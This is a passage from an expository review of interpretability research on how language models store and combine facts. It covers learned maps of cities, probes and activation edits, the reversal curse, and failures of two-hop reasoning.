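Geometric memory explains the success. In the trained models, the vector for a terminus was closer to the vector for the first station on its own line than to the vectors for first stations on other lines. Finding the first station therefore takes one comparison instead of up to ten lookups. When the researchers froze the vectors at their random starting values, which prevented this arrangement, the model failed even after 50,000 passes through the data.

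The arrangement doesn't depend on practice with routes. A model trained only on neighbouring pairs also placed the two ends of each line near each other. With further training on some of the first-station questions, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen lines, then got worse.

Training on both directions of each link did matter. A model trained only on outward pairs, from the centre towards the terminus, couldn't produce routes in either direction. One trained only on inward pairs could trace a route back to the centre, mainly on smaller networks, but couldn't produce the outward route. Noroozizadeh and colleagues connect this to the reversal curse that Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-4. They don't know whether one-way training damages the arrangement or only the model's ability to use it. On tiny networks, the arrangement formed even with training in only one direction.

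They also tried a network in which every line forks at each station. The model did better than chance, but it did much worse when the test routes shared no track with the training routes.

### Why the lookup table loses

A model could fit the neighbouring pairs perfectly with a lookup table, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues found no simple reason why it does not. When they froze the vectors in tiny networks, a single trainable layer stored all the links as a table, so the table isn't too large for the model. Training also found the table faster, in two steps compared with about a hundred for the geometric arrangement.

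The geometric arrangement is not more compact than the table either. For a ring of 1,000 nodes, their formulas give about 10,000 bits for the table, which stores one neighbour for each node, and about 18,000 bits for placing the nodes in two dimensions.

They then studied the simplest model that can learn positions. It has one vector per node and no layers in between, so it can't hold an ordinary lookup table. Each vector had 100 numbers, more than the number of nodes, so nothing forced the model to compress. It still used only a few of the smoothest eigenvectors, and just two for a ring or a grid. Each training step changes the table of vectors, *V*, by

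ΔV = η × C × V

where η is the learning rate and *C* measures the gap between the actual links and the model's current predictions. At the start of training, *C* is approximately the negative of the Laplacian. Each step therefore shrinks every eigenvector's share of the vectors in proportion to its eigenvalue.

For the four villages, the non-constant eigenvectors have eigenvalues of 0.59, 2 and 3.41. If *C* stayed at its starting value and η were 0.1, then after 20 steps the smoothest pattern would keep 30% of its original strength, the next 1%, and the roughest 0.02%. In the real model, *C* changes during training, and its effect on the smoothest patterns falls to nearly zero, so they stop shrinking while the others fade. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this tendency spectral bias. They observed it in small networks and have only a partial proof.

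The smooth patterns carry information about the whole network because they change gradually from one end to the other. Karkada and colleagues' theory of word co-occurrence also relies on slowly varying waves, but there they dominate because short vectors have too few dimensions to represent the other patterns. If smooth patterns also dominate when vectors have plenty of dimensions, large models might develop such layouts too.

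This explains why positions contain global information, but not why a deeper model learns them rather than a table. The vectors in transformers were messier than those in the simplest model, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers mix the two kinds of memory. The balance depends on details of training. A small network with larger random starting values and a low learning rate learned a pure lookup table. In other networks the layout zigzagged, with neighbours far from each other and nodes two steps apart close together. Checking only whether neighbours are close together would miss this structure, although a suitable probe should still be able to read the overall layout.

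### Seven kinds of question about the same cities

The facts in the railway network are all of one kind, but facts about a real place come in many kinds. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested whether learning different kinds of facts leads a model to the same map.

Park took the real coordinates of 5,075 cities with more than 100,000 people and laid them out on a flat map. He gave each city a random number as its name and trained small six-layer transformers on questions about them. A typical line of training data gave the distance between city 0865 and city 4879 as 769. The models never received any coordinates. Park first trained a separate model on each of the seven kinds of question.

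| Task | What the model has to work out | Layout of the cities in its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are | Threads |
| Angle | The angle that three cities form | A two-dimensional sheet |
| Triangle area | The area between three cities | Arcs |
| Perimeter | The length of the outline of several cities | Often a sheet |
| Compass | Which of eight directions leads from one city to another | Separate clusters |
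| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of several others | A diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross | None, as the model failed to learn the task |

A linear probe could read the cities' coordinates from every model that learned its task, though more cleanly from some than from others. Models with good probe scores can therefore have very different layouts. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could not have distinguished a sheet from a bundle of threads if latitude and longitude were readable from both.

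To compare the models, Park used a measure called centred kernel alignment. It first calculates how similar the activations for every pair of cities are within each model, then checks whether the same pairs are similar in both models:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

*K* and *L* are the two centred tables of similarities. The score is 1 if the layouts are the same apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. It was as low as 0.48 between models trained on different single tasks, even with the crossing task excluded. The distance model was the least like the others.

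Training on two tasks made the layouts much more alike. Every pair of two-task models scored above 0.84, including pairs with no task in common. A model trained on distances and areas arranged the cities much like one trained on compass directions and perimeters. With three tasks, the layouts stayed about equally alike in the later layers and became more alike in an earlier one. Layouts also became more alike with more tasks when two models had the same tasks but different random starting values.

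Park offers this as partial evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis, which holds that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks narrows the range of layouts a model can learn. No model learned the crossing task when trained on it alone, but models could learn it when trained on any of the other tasks as well. Park suggests that the other task supplied coordinates that the crossing task could use. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the strongest components of the activations already looked like a world map, without a probe to rotate them into place.

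### Adding cities to a finished map

If a model uses one map for all seven tasks, it should need to learn a new city's location only once. Park tested this with 100 invented cities, which he called Atlantis and placed in the Atlantic around 35° north and 35° west. He fine-tuned the seven-task model, which means he continued its training on a smaller dataset. This contained 100,000 questions of one kind involving the new cities, plus some of the original data so that the model would not forget it. He then asked all seven kinds of question about the new cities.

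He scored the results from 0, for no improvement, to 1, for answers as good as those about ordinary cities. For numerical answers, the scale is logarithmic in the error. If the error on Atlantis began at 1,000 and the error on ordinary cities was 10, then reducing the Atlantis error to 100 would score 0.5.

A model that had learned the new cities only through angle questions improved on all the other tasks. Training on distance questions taught the model only to answer distance questions about the new cities. Distances contain enough information to locate a city, since distances to three known cities that aren't in a straight line fix a point on a flat map. The difference must come from how training uses the information.

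Park then fine-tuned the model on every combination of two tasks, expecting it to do as well on each test as it had after training on the better of the two tasks alone. It often did worse when one of the tasks was distance, so adding distance questions undid some of what the other task had taught. He also fitted a probe to 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate the new ones. The probe put the new cities roughly in the right place after training on angles and compass directions, but failed completely after training on distances and perimeters. Across all the combinations, the errors were nearly ten times larger when distance was one of the tasks.

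A model trained on data that included Atlantis from the start placed the Atlantis cities as accurately as any others, so their Atlantic location did not cause the problem. A model with about four times as many parameters had the same problem with distance.

Park calls distance a divergent task, meaning it produces an unusual layout when a model learns it alone. The similarity between two tasks' layouts in the single-task models partly predicted whether fine-tuning on one would help with the other. He suggests that fine-tuning on a divergent task records new cities in parts of the activations that the model doesn't use for the other tasks. The evidence for this is correlational, and he doesn't explain why distance is the divergent task.

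The seven-task model passes the shared format and global layout tests for its original cities, since one probe works for all of them and their positions are right relative to each other. It can still fail the transfer test for a new city, so a model can have an orderly map yet add new facts to it in a disorderly way. Researchers could easily miss this in an ordinary language model, because they usually probe places the model learned in its original training.

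### City 50337

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on commercial models in *Connecting the Dots* and got a more encouraging result. They wanted to know whether a model could still infer a dangerous fact from hints spread over many documents after the fact itself had been removed from its training text. In one task, the hidden fact was the identity of a city.

"Connecting the Dots" (Treutlein et al., 2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about five hidden cities, Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each given a name such as "City 50337". Each example gave the distance or compass direction between a hidden city and a known one. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't identify the hidden city from its neighbours. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded it to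 the nearest hundred, so that the model couldn't match the figures to distances it had memorised. Each hidden city had about 5,000 examples, none of which included its country, food or real name.

When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 which city the number stood for, it answered correctly 56% of the time on average. It also did well at choosing the country from a list of neighbouring countries. When it had to pick a common food there from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 did no better than a model without the examples. GPT-4o did better than that, but worse than a fine-tuned model.

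This is good evidence of transfer, because the models learned through one kind of question and answered several others. Park's model, by contrast, learned only distances when trained on distances. Treutlein and colleagues also included compass directions, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, since adding a second task to distance did not solve the problem in Park's model. It is more likely that the models had different things to learn. GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to attach a new label to it. It also saw in every prompt that the numbers were a company's codes for real cities. Park's model knew of nothing in the middle of the Atlantic that it could attach the new labels to.

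A side experiment supports this explanation. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even after training on distances to other cities in Turkey. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling it from a small French city. The model seems to have picked the best match from a list of famous cities instead of working out a location and then finding the city there. Treutlein and colleagues chose five very large cities to avoid this problem, so the 56% comes from a favourable case.

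GPT-3.5 also didn't fully connect the new label with its old knowledge. Its estimates of the distance from a hidden city to places at least 2,000 km away were off by 283 km on average, and its estimates for closer places were worse. Treutlein and colleagues think it had trouble giving distances shorter than any in its training examples. A person who had worked out that City 50337 was Paris would remember how far Paris is from Brussels.

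### Ordinary text

It's unclear how much of this applies to models trained on ordinary text. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that their main result comes from arbitrary symbols, small models and particular shapes of network. Language models split names into several tokens, and sentences express links in many ways. They also think a lookup table adequately accounts for unrelated facts. Many facts about people are like this, since knowing the name of one person's mother doesn't help much in predicting anyone else's.

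When real facts do form chains, models often can't follow them without writing out the steps. For example, to give the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace, a model must first find the birthplace. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe the results of such tests as limited or mixed. They suggest that storing facts in only one direction and having too little computation before answering may each explain some of the failures.

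Park's cities also had far more coverage than most real places. Each appeared about 400 times in the distance data alone, always in true statements with the same format, whereas a model may have read about a village only five times, in five different contexts. Merullo and colleagues found that attributes are encoded alike mostly for facts that recur thousands of times, which also suggests that obscure places may never be placed on the shared map.

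The way ordinary models represent categories seems to combine many small facts. Kiho Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database that sorts words into nested groups, such as birds within animals. They examined the vectors that Gemma and Llama 3 models use to score possible next words, after rescaling the vectors so that unrelated concepts should be at right angles.

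They found that the step from a category to one of its subcategories is at right angles to the vector for the category. For example, changing "bird" to "mammal" alters the part of the representation that distinguishes kinds of animal but not the part for "animal". Categories at the same level form the corners of a simple shape, such as a tetrahedron for mammals, birds, reptiles and fish. If this is right, a model doesn't need to store separately that robins, owls and herons are animals, because the vector for each already contains the component for "animal".

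However, right angles can also appear where there is no meaningful structure. Suppose the vectors for "robin", "owl", "cow" and "cat" are unrelated labels, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, as in a lookup table. The animal vector, the average of all four, is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and the bird vector, the average of "robin" and "owl", is (½, ½, 0, 0). The step from animal to bird is then (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼). Its dot product with the animal vector is 1/16 + 1/16 − 1/16 − 1/16 = 0, so the two are at right angles. The same happens with an arbitrary category such as robins and cows.

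The researchers used a more elaborate method than averaging to estimate a category's vector, so this doesn't prove that their result is an artefact. But the right angles alone can't distinguish a real hierarchy from an arbitrary grouping. The better evidence is that words they had left out when estimating a category's vector still tended to line up with it. If words were unrelated labels, the vector for "heron" would have nothing in common with those for "robin" and "owl", so it would not line up with a bird vector estimated from them.

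## Whether models use the structure that probes find

Researchers calculated most of the maps and layouts described so far from a model's activations, but a successful probe doesn't show whether the model itself uses them.

Suppose a model's activation for Marseille contains just two numbers, the city's latitude, 43.3, and a code for France, 7. When a user asks which country Marseille is in, the later layers use only the 7. A probe can recover the latitude perfectly, but if a researcher replaces it with 0, which puts Marseille on the equator, the model still answers "France". The model might use the latitude to answer another question, such as whether Marseille gets much snow. It might also never use the latitude, which could be there only because northern and southern places tend to appear with different words.

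To test whether models use the structure that probes find, Heinzerling and Inui followed their probes with interventions, which changed the birth years in the models' answers. Gurnee and Tegmark changed a few dates by fixing the activation of a single neuron. It is harder to test whether models use representations of location, because a country label explains so much of what a probe finds.

### Davis's distance challenge

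Soon after Gurnee and Tegmark published their map, Marcus asked Ernest Davis, his co-author on *Rebooting AI*, what he thought of it. The map puts some North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic, so Davis suggested asking the model how far one of these cities is from a city that the map places correctly. If the model uses the map, its answer should reflect the wrong position. Davis bet "very long odds" that it wouldn't, and he counted such a result as evidence that the model doesn't use the map. He said anyone who disagreed would have to explain why.

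For example, suppose the probe puts Boston at 42°N, 45°W, in the middle of the Atlantic, and puts Lisbon in the right place. The cities are about 5,100 km apart, but about 3,000 km apart on this map. A model that measures distances on this map should answer 3,000 km. If it answers 5,100 km, it got the figure some other way, perhaps from texts about flights.

However, a probe can put a city in the ocean when the model's own representation doesn't, for example when the name could refer to either of two Birminghams. This is the kind of explanation Davis asked for, because the model could then use its map properly and still answer 5,100 km. A fairer test would compare errors across many pairs of cities. If the model overestimates and underestimates the same distances as the probe's map does, and by similar amounts, the two probably share a source. If the model gets every distance right, there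 are no errors to compare, but a researcher could create the misplacement by editing the activation.

There appears to be no published attempt at either version.

### Which city is further north

The closest existing test uses order instead of distance. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B for people's birth and death years and for the latitudes of places. They kept the people and places that the model got right and paired them in yes-or-no questions, such as whether one person was born before another or whether Cairo's latitude is higher than Jerusalem's. The model therefore had both facts for every comparison.

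With the best of ten wordings, the model answered about 75% of the questions about birth and death years correctly, but only 56% of those about latitude, where guessing would get half. With several of the other wordings, it scored at or very close to 50% on latitude. Its activations did contain the information, since a regression that used only five directions in them predicted all three properties with an R² above 0.8.

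El-Shangiti and colleagues then pushed the activation for the second name in each question along the strongest of these directions, leaving the first name alone. As a control, they pushed it in a random direction. For birth and death years, the fitted direction changed many more answers than the random one did. For latitude, the gap was smaller, and they suggest that the direction may not matter much for this property.

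Two details weaken the result. The measure counts every answer that changed, including changes in the wrong direction, so even the strong results for birth years don't show that a later birth year makes the model answer "born later". In the paper's example, the expected answer to the question about Cairo is "Yes", although Cairo is almost two degrees south of Jerusalem. This may be a slip in the illustration, but similar mistakes in the dataset would pull the latitude score towards 50%.

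Even so, Davis's bet seems right for this model. It can state the latitudes of two cities, and a probe can read both from its activations, yet it can barely identify which is higher. A newer model that reasons before answering would probably do much better, but it could do so by writing down the two latitudes and comparing them. We would then learn little about the map from its success. The models that Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested gave far more accurate star coordinates when asked than a probe could find in their activations.

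De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, gave Gemma 2 2B unfinished sentences that placed one of 249 British towns and cities at various distances from another city, such as "two hundred miles from the city of", and had the model predict the other city's name. They then replaced the activations for the distance with activations from the same sentence with "near" in its place. When they did this in the early layers, at the end of the number, the model's predictions moved towards those it makes for "near", and the effect was mostly larger for longer distances. So the stated distance affects which cities the model predicts. The researchers call the results preliminary, and they didn't check whether those cities lie at the right distance on any map inside the model.

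### Pushing cities towards and away from their coordinates

*More than Correlation* reports the most direct intervention on a model's representations of real places. Its main test used GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters.

1. Give the model a prompt such as "London, Ontario is located in the country of", with the city's district included to separate places that share a name.
2. Take the activation at the last token of the city's name in layer 12, and have a probe predict the city's coordinates from it.
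3. Calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the probe's error changes with each number in the activation.
4. Change the activation slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller, or in the opposite direction to make it larger.
5. Repeat this 80 times, put the edited activation back, and let the remaining layers predict the next word.

As a formula, each step towards the true location is

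h_new = h − ∂L(f(h), Y)/∂h

- *h* is the city's activation.
- *f* is the probe and *f(h)* is the location it predicts.
- *Y* is the true location.
- *L* is the probe's error.

Replacing the minus sign with a plus sign gives a step away from the true location. The table shows how the edits changed the model's predictions.

| | Towards the true location | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Right country ranked first | +0.18 percentage points | about −50 points |
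| Right country in the top five | +0.35 points | about −70 points |
| Average score of the right country | +0.012 | −9.25 |

The model converts each word's score into a probability, and a fall of 9.25 makes a word about 10,000 times less likely relative to a word whose score stays the same. The edits away from the true location left both kinds of accuracy close to zero, while the helpful edits let the model get about two more cities right in every thousand. This gain was consistent across 100 repetitions. The researchers conjecture that better location information could help little because the model was already close to its best, and that removing the information hurt it so much because the model depends on it.

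The procedure itself could also produce this asymmetry. Suppose the probe's loss is squared error, its prediction starts 5° off, and each step changes the remaining error by a tenth. After 80 steps towards the true location, the error is 5 × 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.001°. After 80 steps away from it, the error is 5 × 1.1⁸⁰, or about 10,000°, far beyond the 90° maximum for latitude. The harmful edit keeps growing after the helpful one has nearly stopped. The later layers never received an activation like that in training, so they could fail on it for reasons unrelated to geography. Edits of the same size in random directions would help to settle this, but the researchers report no such control for this test.

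An earlier experiment did include random edits as a control, and they changed nothing. But the answers in that experiment came from a classifier that the researchers had trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. The classifier's accuracy rose as they moved the model's representations of cities towards the true locations and fell as they moved them away. This shows that the edits carry through to the last layer in a form that a classifier can read, but not that the model's own answers depend on them.

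*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) raises a different objection. Models like GPT-Neo learned only to predict text, so the truth of their answers is the wrong measure of their success. Whether an edit changes an answer in the intended way therefore matters more than whether the number of correct answers rises or falls.

### Tokyo in South America

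The researchers tried one edit of this kind, moving the activation for Tokyo until the probe placed it in Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but its answer was still Japan. The researchers took this as evidence that the model has learned a map.

A model with nothing but country labels could give the same result. Suppose again, as with Lille and Marseille, that a city's activation contains only the pattern for its country, such as u_Japan. With five countries, a longitude probe can use the weights

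w = 138 × u_Japan + 128 × u_Korea + 105 × u_China − 52 × u_Brazil − 64 × u_Argentina

where the numbers are the longitudes of the middle of each country. The gradient always points along *w*, so moving Tokyo west means subtracting a multiple of *w* from its activation. To get the prediction from 138°E to Buenos Aires, at 58°W, the multiple has to be about 0.0037. The table shows how much of each label is in Tokyo's activation before and after the edit.

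| Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | 0.49 |
| South Korea | 0 | −0.47 |
| China | 0 | −0.39 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0.19 |
| Argentina | 0 | 0.24 |

After the edit, the Asian labels fall, the South American ones rise, and Japan still ranks first. The model in this example does not represent distance or direction. All the geography is in the weights of the probe, which learned the countries' longitudes from the right answers, and the edit transferred it to the model.

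The same problem affects the main test. The model only has to name a country, so an edit that damages a country label will damage the answers whether or not the model also has coordinates.

### Objects in a described scene

Invented scenes avoid the problem of country labels, because a model can't have learned a fixed location for a cup. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama 3.2 model short descriptions of scenes, such as a cup above a table with a book to the cup's left. A linear probe could read the spatial relations almost perfectly. The researchers reduced the probe's directions to three components, to represent three-dimensional space, and used these to build a vector for each relation.

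They then added one of the vectors to the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model named the direction in which an object lay. They counted the edit as a success if the model's answer contained the intended word. They ran 100 cases for each relation.

| Relation | Success |
|---|---|
| Above | 100% |
| Below | 100% |
| Left | 100% |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |
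| All six | 74.3% |

If the model kept the objects in a three-dimensional scene and the edit moved them around in it, steering toward either end of an axis should work about equally well. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it is spread over several tokens, but "behind" is a single word and did far worse.

The geometry offers a partial explanation. In the full activations, the vectors for "left" and "right" were within about 15° of being exact opposites, while those for "in front" and "behind" were about 84° from opposite, or nearly perpendicular. They look like opposites only after the reduction to three components, which may have discarded much of what marks "behind". This can't be the full explanation, because "above" and "below" were 63° from opposite and steering with both worked perfectly.

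The location of the edit also matters, because a vector added just before the answer may raise the probability of the word "above" without changing the represented position of any object. Tehenan and colleagues tested only one direction of each relation. If an edit puts the cup above the table, the model should also say that the table is below the cup, and that a lamp hanging over the cup is above the table. The uneven rates look more like differences in how easily each of the six words can be elicited than like the effect of changing positions in one space.

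Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, asked a similar question about layouts of objects, family trees, metro maps and other invented structures, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. In their probe, the distance between two items represents how many links separate them, and the direction represents the type of link, such as "left of". The probe could read both in the middle layers. They then asked the model questions about 500 structures, such as which variable is immediately greater than *y*. The model gave the right answer a lower score when the probe misread the types of link, but not when it misread the distances, although the question asks for an immediate neighbour.

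Diego-Simón and colleagues could raise or lower the model's probability of giving the right answer by steering the activation for that answer along the direction for a type of link. They didn't run a matching test for distance. So for these structures there is some evidence that the model uses the type of link between two items, but none yet that it uses the distance between them.

### A taxi in Manhattan

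The clearest case of a model using the structure that probes find comes from a model that only navigates. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a transformer trained only on random taxi rides through Manhattan. Given a ride's starting point, destination and turns so far, the model predicted the next turn.

The researchers calculated a pattern for each intersection by averaging the model's activations whenever the taxi was there and subtracting the overall average. They then looked for pairs of intersections that were one move from the same destination but needed different moves to reach it. For example, a taxi just south of the destination had to move north, while a taxi just west of it had to move east. When the taxi reached the first intersection in a pair, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the activation and added the pattern of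 the second.

The model then chose the move that was right for the second intersection in 93% of 200 scenes. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8% of scenes when the edit used the patterns of random intersections. This experiment avoids several weaknesses of the edits to GPT-Neo. The edit has a target that implies one particular answer, the model itself gives the answer, and the control uses edits of the same kind.

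The experiment also shows that a direction that works well for reading an activation may work poorly for changing it. Probes identified the taxi's intersection with 98% accuracy, but edits along the probes' directions succeeded at most 59% of the time. A weak result from a probe-based edit, like the small gains in GPT-Neo, could therefore be due to the probe rather than the model.

Even the 93% result doesn't show that the model uses a map with distances, because the destination was only one move away and a list of each intersection's neighbours would be enough. Beckmann and colleagues found a structure that comes closer to such a map, a "goal compass", which is a circular arrangement in the activations that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. When they fixed it to a chosen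 direction, the taxi followed that direction for the next 12 moves, typically within about 18°.

They could also read the latitude and longitude of intersections they hadn't used to fit the probe, with an R² of 0.988. That is a much better map than anyone has found in a language model, but they say they haven't shown that the model uses it. The compass may depend on the coordinates, or the model may work out directions in some other way.

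### Moving Marseille to Lille

To show that a language model uses a map and not a country label, a researcher has to change the model's representation of where a place is while keeping it in the same country. Suppose that a researcher edits the activation for Marseille until a probe locates the city where Lille is. Both cities are French, so a model that uses only the label would answer every question about Marseille as before, while a model that uses the city's position on a map should change its answers.

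| Question about Marseille | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to Paris | 660 km | 200 km |
| Distance to Brussels | 840 km | 90 km |
| Distance to Barcelona | 340 km | 1,030 km |
| North or south of Paris? | South | North |

Two of the three distances should fall and the third should rise. A push along the general small-to-large scale that Heinzerling and Inui suspected couldn't produce this pattern, though it might shorten all three distances or lengthen all three. It would be enough for the model to put Marseille closer to Brussels than to Barcelona, and for the changes to be roughly the right size across many cities.

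The edit must also not change Marseille's attributes that don't depend on its location. If the model outputs that Marseille is in Flanders and has no port, that could follow from the new location. But if it gives Lille's mayor and football club, the edit has replaced Marseille with Lille. Random edits of the same size should have no such effects, and the edited activation should stay within the range found among real cities.

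A model with finer labels could still pass this test. A label for "northern France" might be enough to put Marseille near Brussels. To check, a researcher can move Marseille north in small steps. A model that used a map would give a distance to Paris that shrank gradually and then grew again once Marseille had passed, while a model that relied on regional labels would jump from one set of answers to another.

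A model could also fail because its map is too poor to use. Barenholtz found that even his best probe for order within countries, on Llama-2-7B, captured less than a third of the variation. The test would therefore have to start with a model and a part of the world for which a probe can already tell north from south within a single country.

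## Behavioural failures that coexist with internal structure

Models whose activations contain maps, timelines and shared formats also fail questions that would be easy for a person who knew the same facts. These failures are the main evidence that the models' knowledge is fragmented. But a wrong answer can have several causes, and each implies something different about the model's internal structure.

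Suppose that a model can't say which river runs through the capital of Slovakia. There are three possible diagnoses.

- *Missing structure.* The model never learned that the Danube runs through Bratislava.
- *Unreached structure.* The model correctly names the capital of Slovakia and the river in Bratislava when asked separately, but the combined question doesn't bring the second fact into play.
- *Duplicated structure.* The model learned about the river once from Slovak text and again from English text, and nothing connects the two. It may be right in one language and wrong in the other, and correcting one copy leaves the other as it was.

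If the structure is missing, hints and extra reasoning shouldn't help much, and the model should assign the right answer no more probability than a random answer of the same kind. If the structure is present but the model doesn't use it when answering, the model should produce the fact in some other setting, and changing the right activation may restore the answer. If the model has separate copies of the structure, training one should have little effect on the other, and each should require extra training and capacity.

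### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues gave the name "reversal curse" to models' failure to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one they learned it in. To test it on facts that no model could have seen before, they invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 models on short documents about them. Some documents put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. There were 30 facts of each kind, each written in 30 wordings. They also included other facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that such sentences are reversible. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly after fine-tuning.

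| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% accuracy is low partly because descriptions are harder to match exactly than names. In the reverse direction, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training set. Neither a larger dataset nor other model sizes helped.

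In the second test, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked for the child of each parent, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. This test is less conclusive, because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold details about individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

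Newer models have a smaller gap between recalling facts in their original order and in reverse. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, without reasoning, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the original order and 74% when asked in reverse. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Of their 13 models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash did no worse in reverse. However, the facts came from Wikipedia, and other texts may state many of them the other way round, so the smaller gap doesn't show that newer models can reverse a fact they have read in only one order.

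When Calderon and colleagues also posed the questions as multiple choice, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones. They concluded that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But another explanation depends on how a model stores a fact in one direction.

### Why a shared forward encoding doesn't work in reverse

A very simple model could be a table of scores, where each row is a name the model might read and each column is a name it might output next. Its training text includes the facts that Ann's mother is Mia and Ben's mother is Nora. Each example raises the score of the right answer in the row for the name the model has just read.

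| Name read | Ann | Ben | Mia | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nora | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model trained only to output "Mia" after "Ann" can end up giving every name the same score after reading "Mia". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a simplified model trained in one direction scores the right answer to a reverse question no higher than any other answer. This matches what Berglund and colleagues measured in GPT-3.

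Real models encode many facts in a more orderly way than this table. Hernandez and colleagues found that a single matrix could turn many subjects into their attributes. But this doesn't help a model reverse a fact. Suppose a model's early layers add "mother is Mia" to Ann's activation and "mother is Nora" to Ben's, in the same form for every child. One matrix can then extract everyone's mother, so the model passes the shared format test. But a question about Mia's child starts from Mia's activation, and nothing in the training text required the model to add Ann to it. To find Ann, the model would have to go through all the children and check which one the matrix turns into Mia.

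A printed phone book has the same limitation. It lists every subscriber in the same format, but to find out whose number 555 0142 is, you have to read through the entries.

This suggests why multiple choice helps. If the question lists four bands and asks which one played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the model can check each band in the forward direction. Reasoning could help in the same way, because the model can write down a few likely bands and check them. So the results of Calderon and colleagues could mean that the reverse link is missing and the model uses the forward link instead. They could also mean that the reverse link exists but is hard to use, and the behaviour alone doesn't distinguish the two.

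Models can also reverse a fact in the prompt. If the prompt says that Ann's mother is Mia, attention can copy information about Ann into the activation at "Mia" and retrieve it when the question mentions Mia.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that training models on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact, also greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. But this may only give the model a separate link for the reverse direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods in which models learn to fill in hidden words as well as predict the next one. These methods worked only if the training made the model predict the entity that the reverse question asks for. Probes and distances between activations suggested that the models stored the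 two directions as separate entries. A model that answers correctly in both directions may therefore store the same fact twice, which its answers alone would not reveal.

### Two facts the model doesn't combine

Combining facts is a harder test of integration than reversing one, because the model has to use the result of one lookup to start another. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 sets of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on all of them. For 450 sets, the training also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could practise combining facts. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 sets.

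The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. On the combined questions, they did well when they could write out the intermediate step, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

One possible cause is the order in which the layers store facts. If a model retrieves people's birthplaces in layer 10 and Russ's spouse, Hay, in layer 20, it finds Hay too late to look up where she was born. But if facts were spread randomly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in a workable order, and the models would answer about half of the questions. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama 3 to learn the marriages in its first twelve layers and the birthplaces in the next twelve, and it still failed.

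The models could combine the two facts if both were in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama 3 could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language. Across 17 topics, it answered about 20% of these questions correctly. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored around 64% if it had always combined the facts it recalled.

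Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem is the change in Hay's role. "Russ is married to Hay" trains the model to output "Hay", while "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to retrieve a birthplace when it reads "Hay". To answer the combined question, the model has to produce Hay internally and then use the result as if it had read the name. An activation suited to outputting a name may work poorly for looking up facts about the person.

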